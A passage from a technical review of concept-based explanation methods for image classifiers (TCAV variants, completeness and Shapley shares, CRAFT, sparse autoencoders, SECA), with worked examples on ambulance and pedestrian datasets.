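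The comparison pictures affect the vector as much as the examples do. When Nicolson and colleagues examined a skin cancer classifier using random comparison pictures, the linear classifiers recognised medical concepts with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the vector for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, perhaps because both had the same comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores.

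They recommend three checks on concept vectors rather than giving up on them: testing several layers, checking whether the vectors of related concepts are similar in the way one would expect, and mapping which parts of the image each vector depends on. These checks can show that a score is unreliable but cannot correct it.

### Attempts to improve the scores

Schrouff and colleagues addressed TCAV's failure to measure the size of an effect. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had nothing to do with the answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV uses only their sign.

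Their variant, integrated conceptual sensitivity, compares the network's output for an image with its output for a baseline, such as the same activations with some of the concept removed. In that case it has a simple form:

ICS(x) = h(a) − h(a − λv)

Here a is the image's activations and λ is the amount of the concept to remove. Averaging these differences over a class gives a global score that stays small when the effect is weak. On the bars, the variant no longer made colour look important.

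With the coloured stamps, the result would depend on the baseline. Subtracting the same λ from y in every photograph changes the score for "woman" by λt, which averages to zero, so yellow again looks irrelevant. Schrouff and colleagues also propose a baseline that removes the concept entirely. In the imaginary layer this sets y to 0, which lowers the score from 1 to 0 for every photograph of a woman. Colour and time would then each have a score of 1, for men as well as for women. The auditor would learn that colour and time matter, but not that the classifier uses them together.

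Other researchers have tried to make each vector represent only its own concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty during training that pushes the vectors of different concepts towards right angles, so that changing one concept affects the others less. Delzer and Bender report that the usual vectors are susceptible to noise, and that an alternative, the pattern concept activation vector, captures a concept's direction better when noise is present. They also note that the examples and comparison pictures usually need to come from the same class. To get a vector for "cross", for instance, the auditor would compare ambulances with a cross to ambulances without one.

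Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) designed *ConEx* to keep the background out of the concept vector. A language model suggests visual features for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a second model outlines them in the images. At every layer of the network, ConEx discards the activations from outside the outlined segment. The concept vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the concept minus the average of 100 that show other concepts.

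To measure purity, Elisha and colleagues calculated how closely each vector's direction matched that of the activations of new segments showing the concept. On ResNet50, a standard network, the average similarity was 0.68 for ConEx and 0.53 for ACE, where 1 would be perfect. They devised this measure themselves, and it may favour ConEx because the new segments went through the same masking. In a separate test, they revealed the most important parts of an image first and tracked the classifier's output. Replacing ConEx's vectors with ones built ACE's way lowered the result from 59.2 to 57.5, so purer vectors seem to help modestly.

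ConEx also keeps only features that appear in at least 15 percent of a class's images and overlap sufficiently with the object. This filter removes noise, but it could remove the blue sky behind the ambulances too. ConEx combines several concepts in one saliency map, but its global result is again a separate number for each concept.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that such repairs leave the underlying mistake in place, which is to analyse each concept in isolation. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, then audited it on images where they had added the outline to some of the melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to use the outline, so the outline's importance should have been zero. But one method, which checks whether a linear classifier can detect a concept in a layer, attributed up to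 12 percent of the total importance to the outline as its correlation with melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Scores from concept vectors also stayed high.

Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the class label together and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one that contributes more. In the same audit, ICON assigned the outline less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers. ICON also measures how much of the variation none of the concepts explains. A large remainder can mean that an important concept is missing from the list, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way a linear method cannot capture.

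## Sets of concepts that together account for a prediction

Separate scores for the cross, the light and the sky do not show an auditor whether the list is missing an important concept. Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score to measure this in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the classifier's accuracy.

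### The completeness score

The method starts with one layer of the classifier and a set of concept directions in that layer. For each part of a photograph, it calculates how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction and sets weak values to zero. A small extra network, g, then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept scores alone. Finally, the rest of the original classifier turns the rebuilt activations into a prediction. The completeness η of the set is:

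η = (A(concepts) − A(chance)) / (A(classifier) − A(chance))

A(concepts) is the best accuracy that any choice of g can achieve, A(chance) is the accuracy of random guessing, and A(classifier) is the accuracy of the unaltered classifier. Suppose the ambulance classifier is right 90 percent of the time, guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and predictions from the concepts are right 80 percent of the time. Completeness is then (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75.

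Yeh and colleagues kept the original classifier's later layers rather than training a new classifier on the concept scores. They wanted the result to depend on the classifier under study, and training only g takes much less computation.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out A(concepts) for the simplest case, with two classes and a single concept that is either present or absent. It is how often someone who sees only whether the concept is present would match the classifier by always making the better guess. Suppose half the photographs contain a cross, and the classifier labels 90 percent of those with a cross and 30 percent of those without as "ambulance". Guessing "ambulance" for photographs with a cross and "van" for the rest matches the classifier 90 and 70 percent of the time, or 80 percent overall.

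That example counts agreement with the classifier's answers, whereas Yeh and colleagues count correct labels. If the classifier and the predictions made from the concepts are each right on 90 percent of photographs but wrong on different ones, they disagree on 20 percent of all photographs, even though completeness is 1.

### Dividing the credit

Completeness belongs to the whole set. To divide it among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. They call the result ConceptSHAP. A concept's share is the completeness it adds when it joins the set, averaged over every order in which the concepts could join. For m concepts, the share of concept i is:

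s(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [(m − |S| − 1)! × |S|! / m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

Here |S| is the number of concepts in S. With three concepts, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one concept and 1/3 when it contains two.

Suppose an auditor tests a cross, an orange stripe and blue sky. Most ambulances with a cross also have a stripe, so the two largely duplicate each other. The classifier's accuracy is again 90 percent, and the other accuracies are invented:

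| Concepts | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Cross | 78% | 0.70 |
| Stripe | 76% | 0.65 |
| Sky | 62% | 0.30 |
| Cross and stripe | 80% | 0.75 |
| Cross and sky | 86% | 0.90 |
| Stripe and sky | 84% | 0.85 |
| All three | 88% | 0.95 |

The cross adds 0.70 to the empty set, 0.10 to the stripe, 0.60 to the sky and 0.10 to the stripe and sky together. Its share is therefore:

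0.70/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.60/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.38

The same calculation gives 0.33 for the stripe and 0.23 for the sky, and the three shares add up to 0.95.

The sky has the smallest share, yet removing it lowers completeness the most, to 0.75, compared with 0.85 without the cross and 0.90 without the stripe. This is because the cross and the stripe can stand in for each other, while no other concept can replace the sky. The shares also depend on which other concepts are in the list. If the auditor drops the stripe and recalculates, the share of the cross rises from 0.38 to 0.65, although the classifier has not changed.

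Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the completeness of the set, interchangeable concepts must get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything must get zero, and the shares from a weighted sum of two completeness scores must equal the same weighted sum of their shares. These conditions make the division fair, but the shares don't show how concepts interact. In the pedestrian photographs with coloured stamps, the colour alone and the time alone each have a completeness of 0, while both together have a completeness of 1, so each gets a share of 0.5. Two perfect duplicates, either of which is enough on its own, also get 0.5 each. An auditor who sees only the shares cannot tell whether the classifier needs both concepts or either one. The completeness of the separate subsets would distinguish these cases, so an auditor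 should ask for those scores as well.

### Searching for a complete set

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. Their program adjusts the concept directions and g together to make the predictions as accurate as possible. It also rewards directions close to the activations of actual image patches and penalises directions that resemble each other.

They tested it on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five affected the labels, some of them through an "exclusive or". Twenty graduate students looked at the patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches shared. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, 3.8 with k-means clustering and 3.0 with a version of ACE, the program that clusters image segments. The other methods often found the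 same shape twice or found shapes that did not affect the labels.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the program started with 70 concepts and had 53 left after near duplicates were removed. Because it searched all classes at once, it found concepts that several classes share, such as grass, which was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Fifty-three concepts have about nine million billion subsets, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values instead of calculating every term.

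### Splitting activations into strengths and directions

Another way to find a set of concepts is to look for a few directions that can rebuild the activations themselves. The program puts the activations into a table, A, with a row for each image or piece of an image and a column for each activation. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

U contains the strength of each concept in each image, and W contains the direction of each concept. Suppose a layer has three activations, the direction for "light" is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for "stripe" is (0, 1, 3). An image with a light of strength 1 and a stripe of strength 2 then has the activations 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6). The program is given many rows like (2, 3, 6) and has to find both the directions and the strengths.

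*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds an explanation method on this idea. To explain the class "ambulance", CRAFT collects all the images that the classifier labels as ambulances, rightly or wrongly, so that the concepts also cover its mistakes. It cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the normal input size. ACE instead cuts out irregular segments and fills in the area around them, which can produce misleading activations. Modern classifiers are usually trained on crops, so they handle them better than filled-in segments.

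CRAFT then runs the crops through the network up to a late layer and factorises the activations using non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in U or W. Concepts can therefore add to each other but not cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The researchers used 25 concepts in all their experiments. To analyse a new photograph, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the strengths.

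Some concepts remain hard to interpret because late layers merge different features of the same class. CRAFT breaks these concepts down recursively. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer, where the features are still separate. A vague concept such as "side of the vehicle" might split into a stripe, a door and lettering.

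CRAFT then measures how much each concept matters. It multiplies the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is:

S(i) = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (variance of Y when all concepts vary)

A concept's index includes its interactions with other concepts. Suppose the ambulance score is the strength of the light multiplied by the strength of the stripe, and both strengths are 1 before the random changes. Each concept then has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the light and the stripe. If the score were the sum of the strengths, each index would be 0.5. A total above 1 therefore means that some concepts interact, but with 25 concepts the total isn't enough to identify which ones.

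CRAFT can draw a separate saliency map for each concept. In one example, a network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which it located on the ground and the astronaut's legs. In pictures of shovels, people clearing snow often wear such trousers.

### How well CRAFT worked

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Each CRAFT group had 22 to 32 participants.

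| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The husky task involved a biased classifier. By the last session, participants with CRAFT predicted 95.5 percent of its answers correctly, compared with 62.9 percent for those without explanations. The leaves task involved features that lay people find hard to see, and participants did only slightly better with CRAFT than with the best saliency maps. In the fox task, which involved complicated errors, no method helped. Participants with CRAFT predicted about half the answers correctly, no better than guessing.

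The row without maps is the most relevant to an auditor who wants a global explanation, because those participants saw only the concepts for the class as a whole. Without the maps, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best saliency method on huskies and slightly behind it on leaves, so much of its advantage seems to come from combining global concepts with maps of individual images.

The researchers tested recursion on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people, who had to spot the odd one out among five crops. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised the success rate from 70 to 75 percent among experts, which could be chance, and from 61 to 67 percent among lay people. When asked which group a crop fitted better, both experts and lay people chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. A narrower group will usually look like a better fit, though, so this is weak evidence that the classifier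 treats the sub-concept as a unit.

The CRAFT paper tested fidelity by removing concepts in order of importance and tracking the class score. With 100,000 images and five repetitions, the score fell faster when the concepts were ranked by Sobol index than by TCAV score. CRAFT also passed a basic check, because its concepts were mostly just distributions of colour when the network's weights were random.

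A factorisation can have several solutions of similar quality, so CRAFT is not guaranteed to find the same concepts on every run. But Fel, Picard and colleagues report little variation between their runs. They also note that the method needs enough images of a class, and that some of its concepts are hard to name.

### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that several methods for finding concepts solve the same problem, known as dictionary learning. Each method searches for the U and W that rebuild A with the smallest error. The methods differ only in the constraints they place on U and W.

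K-means clustering, which ACE uses, gives each image piece exactly one concept with a strength of 1, so a piece that shows both a light and a stripe has to be assigned to one or the other. Principal component analysis allows any mixture of concepts, including negative strengths, but requires the concepts' directions to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative factorisation allows mixtures but no negative strengths.

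The researchers compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the network ResNet50:

| Method | Error in rebuilding activations | Strengths equal to zero | Instability across subsets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Principal components reconstruct the activations with the least error, as theory predicts, but every image then involves every concept, and different samples of images give different concepts. The components are also directions in which images vary, so "wheel" may not appear among them if every ambulance photograph shows wheels in the same way. Non-negative factorisation is a compromise, with an error close to the minimum and fairly stable concepts.

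Every method also needs a second step to measure importance, because a concept can be prominent in the activations without affecting the prediction, as grass might be in a photograph of a St Bernard. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that several simple measures rank concepts optimally in the last layer before the class scores. This is because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the concepts' separate contributions add up to the score.

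This makes the last layer convenient, but a combination such as "light and stripe" would look like a single concept there, because an earlier layer must already have merged the two.

A concept's importance can also differ from image to image. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 percent of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 percent of the time. Sorting ambulance photographs by their most important concept could reveal a small group that the classifier recognises mainly by the sky.

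### Concepts with many directions

CRAFT represents each concept as a single direction. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) allows a concept to span several directions, as a flat surface does. The concept "tyre" could then include tyres seen from the front and from the side, even if their activations differ.

The method takes the activations at each position in the last layer and groups activations that it can express as combinations of one another. It then finds the main directions within each group, which together define a concept. The part of the activations that lies outside all the concepts is the remainder. Since the class score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept, a contribution from the remainder and a constant.

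MCD also has its own completeness score, which it calculates directly from the classifier's weights without training an extra network:

η = 1 − |w(outside)|² / |w|²

Here w is the vector of weights for the class, and w(outside) is the part that none of the concepts covers. If w has length 10 and the uncovered part has length 6, completeness is 1 − 36/100, or 0.64. This number is not comparable with the score of Yeh and colleagues, because a set of concepts could cover half of w and still recover nearly every prediction if the photographs hardly vary in the uncovered directions.

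For the class "police van", MCD found five concepts with a completeness of 0.5. Judging by the example images, they were windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. In one photograph, the first two contributed most of the class score, and the remainder, mostly background, lowered it. An auditor would notice the buildings, which have nothing to do with whether a vehicle is a police van.

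Across ten classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while principal components needed 146.7. This comparison favors MCD because each of its concepts had about 44 dimensions, so together they used roughly 210 directions, more than the principal components did. MCD's shorter list helps the reader only if each concept makes sense as a unit. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single huge concept would score even better but be useless.

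The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts had a completeness of 0.89 in one version of ResNet50 but only 0.49 in another with the same architecture and a newer training procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts had a lower completeness in the newer version than three had in the older one, although the newer version was slightly more accurate. A limit of five or ten concepts can therefore be adequate for one classifier but leave half of another unexplained.

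### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on finding concepts uses sparse autoencoders. These solve the same problem as CRAFT, but a small neural network calculates the concept strengths. Its first part, the encoder, turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of strengths z. Its second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild a from z:

z = σ(aW + b), a ≈ zD

W and b are the encoder's weights and constants, each row of D is a concept's direction, and σ sets negative values to zero. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so each image involves only a few concepts even if the dictionary contains thousands. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce the error in the rebuilt activations.

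Sparse autoencoders can learn from far more data than the older methods. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained them on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with five times as many concepts as the layer had activations. The concepts apply to every class, so an auditor could check whether the same "blue sky" concept appears for ambulances, aeroplanes and kites.

However, training the same autoencoder twice can produce different concepts, so an auditor could find a "sky" concept in one run and not in the next, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Many different sets of directions rebuild the activations about equally well, and the random starting values determine which set training produces. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired each concept with its best match in another run and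 measured how similar their directions were, where 1 means identical. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, the average was 0.54. As a rough approximation, they interpret a value of this size as half the concepts reappearing and half being new. In one case, the second most important concept for rabbits had no close counterpart in another run.

Their solution, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

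D = WC

In this formula, C contains 32,000 typical activations found by k-means clustering, and W now contains the averaging weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1 for each concept. Directions can therefore no longer drift to places where no image has activations. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from the average.

The relaxed version raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93. It accounted for 89.3 percent of the variation in the activations, almost as much as the ordinary version's 89.5 percent. In the published pseudocode, training always starts with the concepts at the cluster centres rather than at random positions, which may explain some of the agreement between runs.

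A method could find the same wrong concepts every time, so two other tests are more informative than stability. For each class in ResNet50, the researchers found the concept closest to the direction the classifier uses for that class. With the largest dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.62 for the relaxed version and 0.31 for the ordinary one. They also made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own concept. On DINOv2, the relaxed version's concepts detected the objects with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary version. In ordinary photographs, the relaxed version's concepts included one for the shadows of dogs and one for barbers but not their customers.

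### Building the concepts into the classifier

All these methods approximate the activations, but the classifier still uses the originals, including the parts that can't be rebuilt from the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removed this gap by placing a sparse autoencoder inside the classifier. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activations, so the concepts are complete by construction.

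They also replaced the network's ordinary layers with B-cos layers, which have no added constants. For any given image, such a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights that depends on that input. A chain of these layers amounts to a single multiplication, so the class score is an exact sum:

score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + ...

The same arithmetic traces the strength of each concept back to individual pixels. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". By contrast, CRAFT has to estimate both a concept's importance and its position in the image.

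Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also developed a measure of whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. It uses a second vision network to compute how similar the areas that activate the concept are, then subtracts the similarity of randomly chosen areas. By this measure, FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods. Participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive.

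An auditor can't use FaCT to examine an existing Inception V3 or VGG16 network, because it isn't a post-hoc method. Its weights also change with the image, so removing the yellow, which contributes 4.3 percent, would not necessarily lower the score by 4.3 percent. Removing it could change the contributions of other concepts too.

### Does a complete set explain the classifier?

A complete set of concepts can be useless as an explanation. Suppose the auditor uses a single concept, "looks like an ambulance to this classifier", and measures it as the ambulance score minus the van score. This concept recovers every prediction, so its completeness is 1, but the auditor learns nothing about how crosses or skies affect the predictions.

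A less extreme case is Yeh and colleagues' test on a film-review classifier, where four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted largely of negative phrases, with words like "worst" and "awful", and the other two were mostly positive. Adding phrases from the most negative concept to reviews lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10. But a reader who already knows that the classifier separates positive reviews from negative ones gains little from learning that it responds to praise and criticism.

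Completeness therefore tests whether a set of concepts is missing something. Yeh and colleagues note that it does not show that the concepts are meaningful. They suggest that if a set is highly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on features that are hard to explain.

Researchers disagree about what to do in that case. Yeh and colleagues steer their search towards concepts that match coherent image patches. Vielhaben and colleagues reject this for post-hoc methods because it could make the classifier seem easier to understand than it is. They accept that their own concepts may confuse non-experts at first. Their argument is stronger for an audit, provided that somebody then interprets the concepts. An auditor who sees a confusing concept at least knows that part of the classifier's behaviour remains unexplained.

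### Cutting the set to ten

A complete set of concepts is usually too large to use without reducing it. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using concept relevance propagation, a method from Achtibat and colleagues that can produce a separate map for every group of activations in a network. For ResNet-34, that means about 8,000 maps for one photograph. Kondapaneni and colleagues selected the strongest maps and used non-negative factorisation to condense them into ten.

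They tested the result on 300 photographs of five similar bird species. They used an identification guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology to outline the features that distinguish the species, then measured how well the best-matching map overlapped with each feature. The ten maps did only slightly worse than a set thirty times as large, which is encouraging because a larger set has more chances to contain a good match.

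The test measures coherence, because it gives credit only for features that birdwatchers use. If the network had relied on the branches behind a bird, the factorisation could have left them out without lowering the test result.

A high completeness score gives little protection against such a loss. Suppose a source tag determines the ambulance classifier's answer on one ambulance photograph in fifty, and half of all photographs show ambulances. Leaving the tag out of the set can then lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the classifier is 90 percent accurate and guessing is 50 percent accurate, completeness would fall by at most 0.025. A program that keeps the ten concepts with the largest shares would probably discard the tag. The auditor could still find it by checking the photographs where predictions from the ten concepts differ from the full classifier's.

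## Combinations of concepts found by statistics on annotated images

The methods in the previous section find directions in the classifier's activations, and somebody then has to work out what each direction means. SECA instead has people name what they see in the marked areas of saliency maps, then uses standard statistics to find which words, alone or in combination, are associated with each predicted class. The result can be a logical combination such as "stripe and no light".

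### From photographs to a table

SECA has five steps. The first is to make a saliency map for each photograph in a random sample. Plain maps are noisy because the derivatives can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SECA therefore uses SmoothGrad, which makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their maps:

M(x) = (1/n) × [m(x + noise 1) + ... + m(x + noise n)]

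Here m is the plain map and M is the smoothed one. Balayn and colleagues used ten copies. Soilis had compared SmoothGrad with two other methods on pedestrian photographs with planted cues, such as a grey box in the corner. All three marked the cues to some extent, but one produced noisier maps and another's maps changed a lot with its settings.

In the second step, annotators see the photograph next to a copy with the map laid over it. They draw a box around each marked area, name the object in one word and list its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". They do not learn which class the network predicted, because knowing it could influence their choice of words.

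The third step merges words that mean the same thing. After correcting the spelling, a program turns each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. It then groups the embeddings by k-means clustering and names each group after its most central word. The clustering merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". It also put a lobster's "antenna" among words for network equipment, because the embeddings don't depend on the picture.

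The fourth step produces a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each concept. A 1 means that an annotator found the concept in a marked area:

| Photograph | Predicted class | Cross | Orange | Orange cross | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Ambulance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second photograph might show a blue cross and an orange stripe. Objects, attributes and object-attribute pairs have separate columns, so an auditor can ask whether crosses matter, whether anything orange matters, or whether only orange crosses matter.

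The table does not record how strongly the map marked each area, so Soilis also tried a version that used the map's average brightness inside each box. This hardly changed the results for pedestrians, but sometimes changed them for vehicles. For example, a window together with the side of the vehicle was salient in 61 percent of ambulances and 31 percent of vans, a clear difference in the yes-or-no table. The difference was no longer significant when brightness was used, because the maps marked these areas more strongly on vans than on ambulances.

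### Measuring the association

The fifth step is the analysis. Suppose the sample contains 100 photographs that the network classified as ambulances and 100 that it classified as vans, with these results for "stripe":

| Predicted class | Stripe salient | Stripe not salient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Van | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

If the stripe had no connection with the prediction, one would expect it to be salient in 45 photographs of each class and not salient in 55. The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

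χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 25²/45 + 25²/45 + 25²/55 + 25²/55 = 50.5

With two classes, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the stripe passes easily. SECA discards concepts that fail this test.

Chi-square grows with the number of photographs, so it is a poor measure of how strong an association is. SECA therefore converts it into Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

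V = √(χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

N is the number of photographs, r is the number of classes, and c is the number of values in the concept's column, which is always two. The stripe's typicality score is V, which here is √(50.5/200), or about 0.50.

A concept has to be common to get a high score. In Soilis's experiments, "lobster claw" was salient in 80 percent of the lobster pictures and none of the other fish pictures, and its V was 0.85. Red hair was salient in 4 percent of the women's pictures and none of the men's, and its V was only 0.12. If a source tag determined the prediction on one ambulance photograph in fifty, it would be salient in about three ambulances and no vans in a sample of 150 of each. V would be 0.10 and chi-square 3.0, so SECA would discard the tag.

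V also has no sign, so the auditor has to look at the counts to see which class a concept is associated with. This is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, Balayn and colleagues stamped the time on the men's photographs, but when discussing the results, they link "hour" and "minute" to the women.

### AND, OR and NOT

A combination is a new column calculated from existing ones. "Stripe AND light" is 1 if both concepts are salient, "stripe OR light" is 1 if at least one of them is, and "NOT stripe" swaps the zeros and ones. SECA tests the new column like the others. For validation, the auditor can enter any query with these operators. For exploration, SECA takes the concepts that passed the test on their own, adds their NOT columns and the AND columns for all pairs, and tests these too.

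NOT adds no information when applied to a single concept. "NOT stripe" is true for 30 ambulances and 80 vans, which gives the same V of 0.50 as "stripe". NOT becomes useful when combined with other concepts.

The pedestrian photographs with coloured stamps show what a combination can add. With 100 photographs for each type of stamp, neither yellow nor the time distinguishes the sexes on its own, so V is 0 for each. Yellow together with the time, however, appears on 100 of the women's photographs and none of the men's. For a table with two rows and two columns, V has a simple form:

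V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of women's photographs with and without the combination, and c and d are the same for men:

V = |100 × 200 − 100 × 0| / √(200 × 200 × 100 × 300) = 0.58

Balayn and colleagues reported a score of 0.6 each for "yellow hour" and "yellow minute", very close to this figure. The score is well below 1 because the combination covers only half of the women's photographs. The full rule, "yellow AND time, or neither", would score 1, but the auditor would have to think of it and enter it as a query.

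SECA found the yellow hour only because the annotators recorded "hour" as an object and "yellow" as its attribute, so the pair already had its own column. Neither "yellow" nor "hour" should pass the test alone, so SECA would not have built an AND column for them.

Two separate objects would not have this advantage. In another version of the photographs, the women's pictures were stamped with either a date alone or a date, time and city, and the men's with either a date and time or a date and city. Neither the city nor the time distinguishes the sexes by itself. Soilis still found "city AND hour", with a V of 0.45, but his version of the method built every possible pair. That produced 1,265 columns for the ordinary pedestrian photographs, or 3,932 with NOT, and more tests produce more chance findings. SECA can miss such combinations if it builds pairs only from concepts that pass on their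 own.

### Rules and trees

SECA has two other tools for finding combinations, including longer ones. The first is association rule mining, which supermarkets use to find products that customers buy together. It scores a rule such as "stripe → ambulance" by its lift:

lift = P(ambulance, given a stripe) / P(ambulance) = (70/90) / (100/200) = 1.56

A photograph with a salient stripe is 1.56 times as likely to be classified as an ambulance as a photograph picked at random from the sample. This ratio, called the lift, is 1 when there is no association and at most 2 when the two classes are equally common.

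The program, called Apriori, first finds all concepts that occur in at least a set share of the photographs. It then combines these into pairs, keeps the pairs that are common enough, extends them to triples, and so on. This saves work because a combination can't be more common than its rarest member. Apriori selects concepts by frequency rather than by association with a class, so it could find "city AND hour" even though neither concept means anything alone. For ambulances, Soilis obtained a lift of 1.95 for a black window with an orange stripe and 1.82 for the orange stripe alone.

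Lift has the opposite weakness to V, because it ignores how common a concept is. Any concept that occurs in only one class gets the maximum lift for that class, even if it occurs only once. In the fish task, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19, although one covered 25 percent of the photographs and another 10 percent. Soilis therefore required rules to cover at least 20 percent of the photographs, but this threshold would also hide a rare fault.

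The second tool is a decision tree. It splits the photographs by the concept that best separates the predicted classes, then splits each group again in the same way. For the vehicles, the most important concept in the tree was the stripe. The emergency light came second and was considerably less important. In the pedestrian task, one branch was defined as "not long, no ear, no background, not black and no road". It contained 25 of the 300 photographs, and the network had classified 96 percent of those 25 as men.

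With 78 visual elements and only 300 photographs, a tree can fit chance patterns in the sample. Balayn and colleagues therefore recommend trusting only the first few levels and the branches with high accuracy. A tree also splits on one concept at a time, so it can miss the combination of colour and time when neither helps alone.

### Recovering planted cues

To test whether SECA's results are correct, Balayn and colleagues planted four kinds of text in the pedestrian photographs:

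| Stamps on women's photographs | Stamps on men's photographs | Examples of results (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date with time | hour 0.93, NOT hour 0.93 |
| White date | Yellow date | yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
| Date, or date with time and city | Date with time, or date with city | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50, city AND hour 0.45 |
| White date, or yellow date with time | Yellow date, or white date with time | yellow hour 0.60, white minute 0.53 |

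According to Soilis, the networks classified at least 98.98 percent of the test images correctly. SECA recovered the cue in all four cases. This is the best evidence for the method, since the third and fourth cases require a combination. But the researchers annotated the images themselves, and they knew what to expect.

The results also included concepts that probably didn't matter. Balayn and colleagues write that these always scored below 0.2, and ignore concepts under that threshold. Their example is "coat", which scored 0.19 because coats appeared next to the text. But Soilis's full results for the white and yellow dates include "shirt" with a V of 0.62, perhaps for the same reason, so an auditor can't assume that every concept above 0.2 matters to the network.

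In a subtler test without stamps, the researchers trained a network on photographs selected so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away. The network could then classify people by whether a face was visible instead of by hair length. For the ordinary photographs, the main concepts were long and short hair, while "hair" alone was not significant. For the selected photographs, "hair" scored 0.71, "neck" 0.61 and "cheek" 0.48. Hair without a nose, which matches the back of a head, was more typical of women than hair alone.

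### Stripes, lights and water

In the network pretrained on ImageNet, the concept most strongly associated with ambulances was the stripe, with a V of 0.50, while "orange" scored 0.38. After further training on the two vehicle classes, the flashing light had the strongest association at 0.61, "blue light" scored 0.53 and the cross 0.39. The concepts listed for the two networks do not include the blue sky from the paper's opening example.

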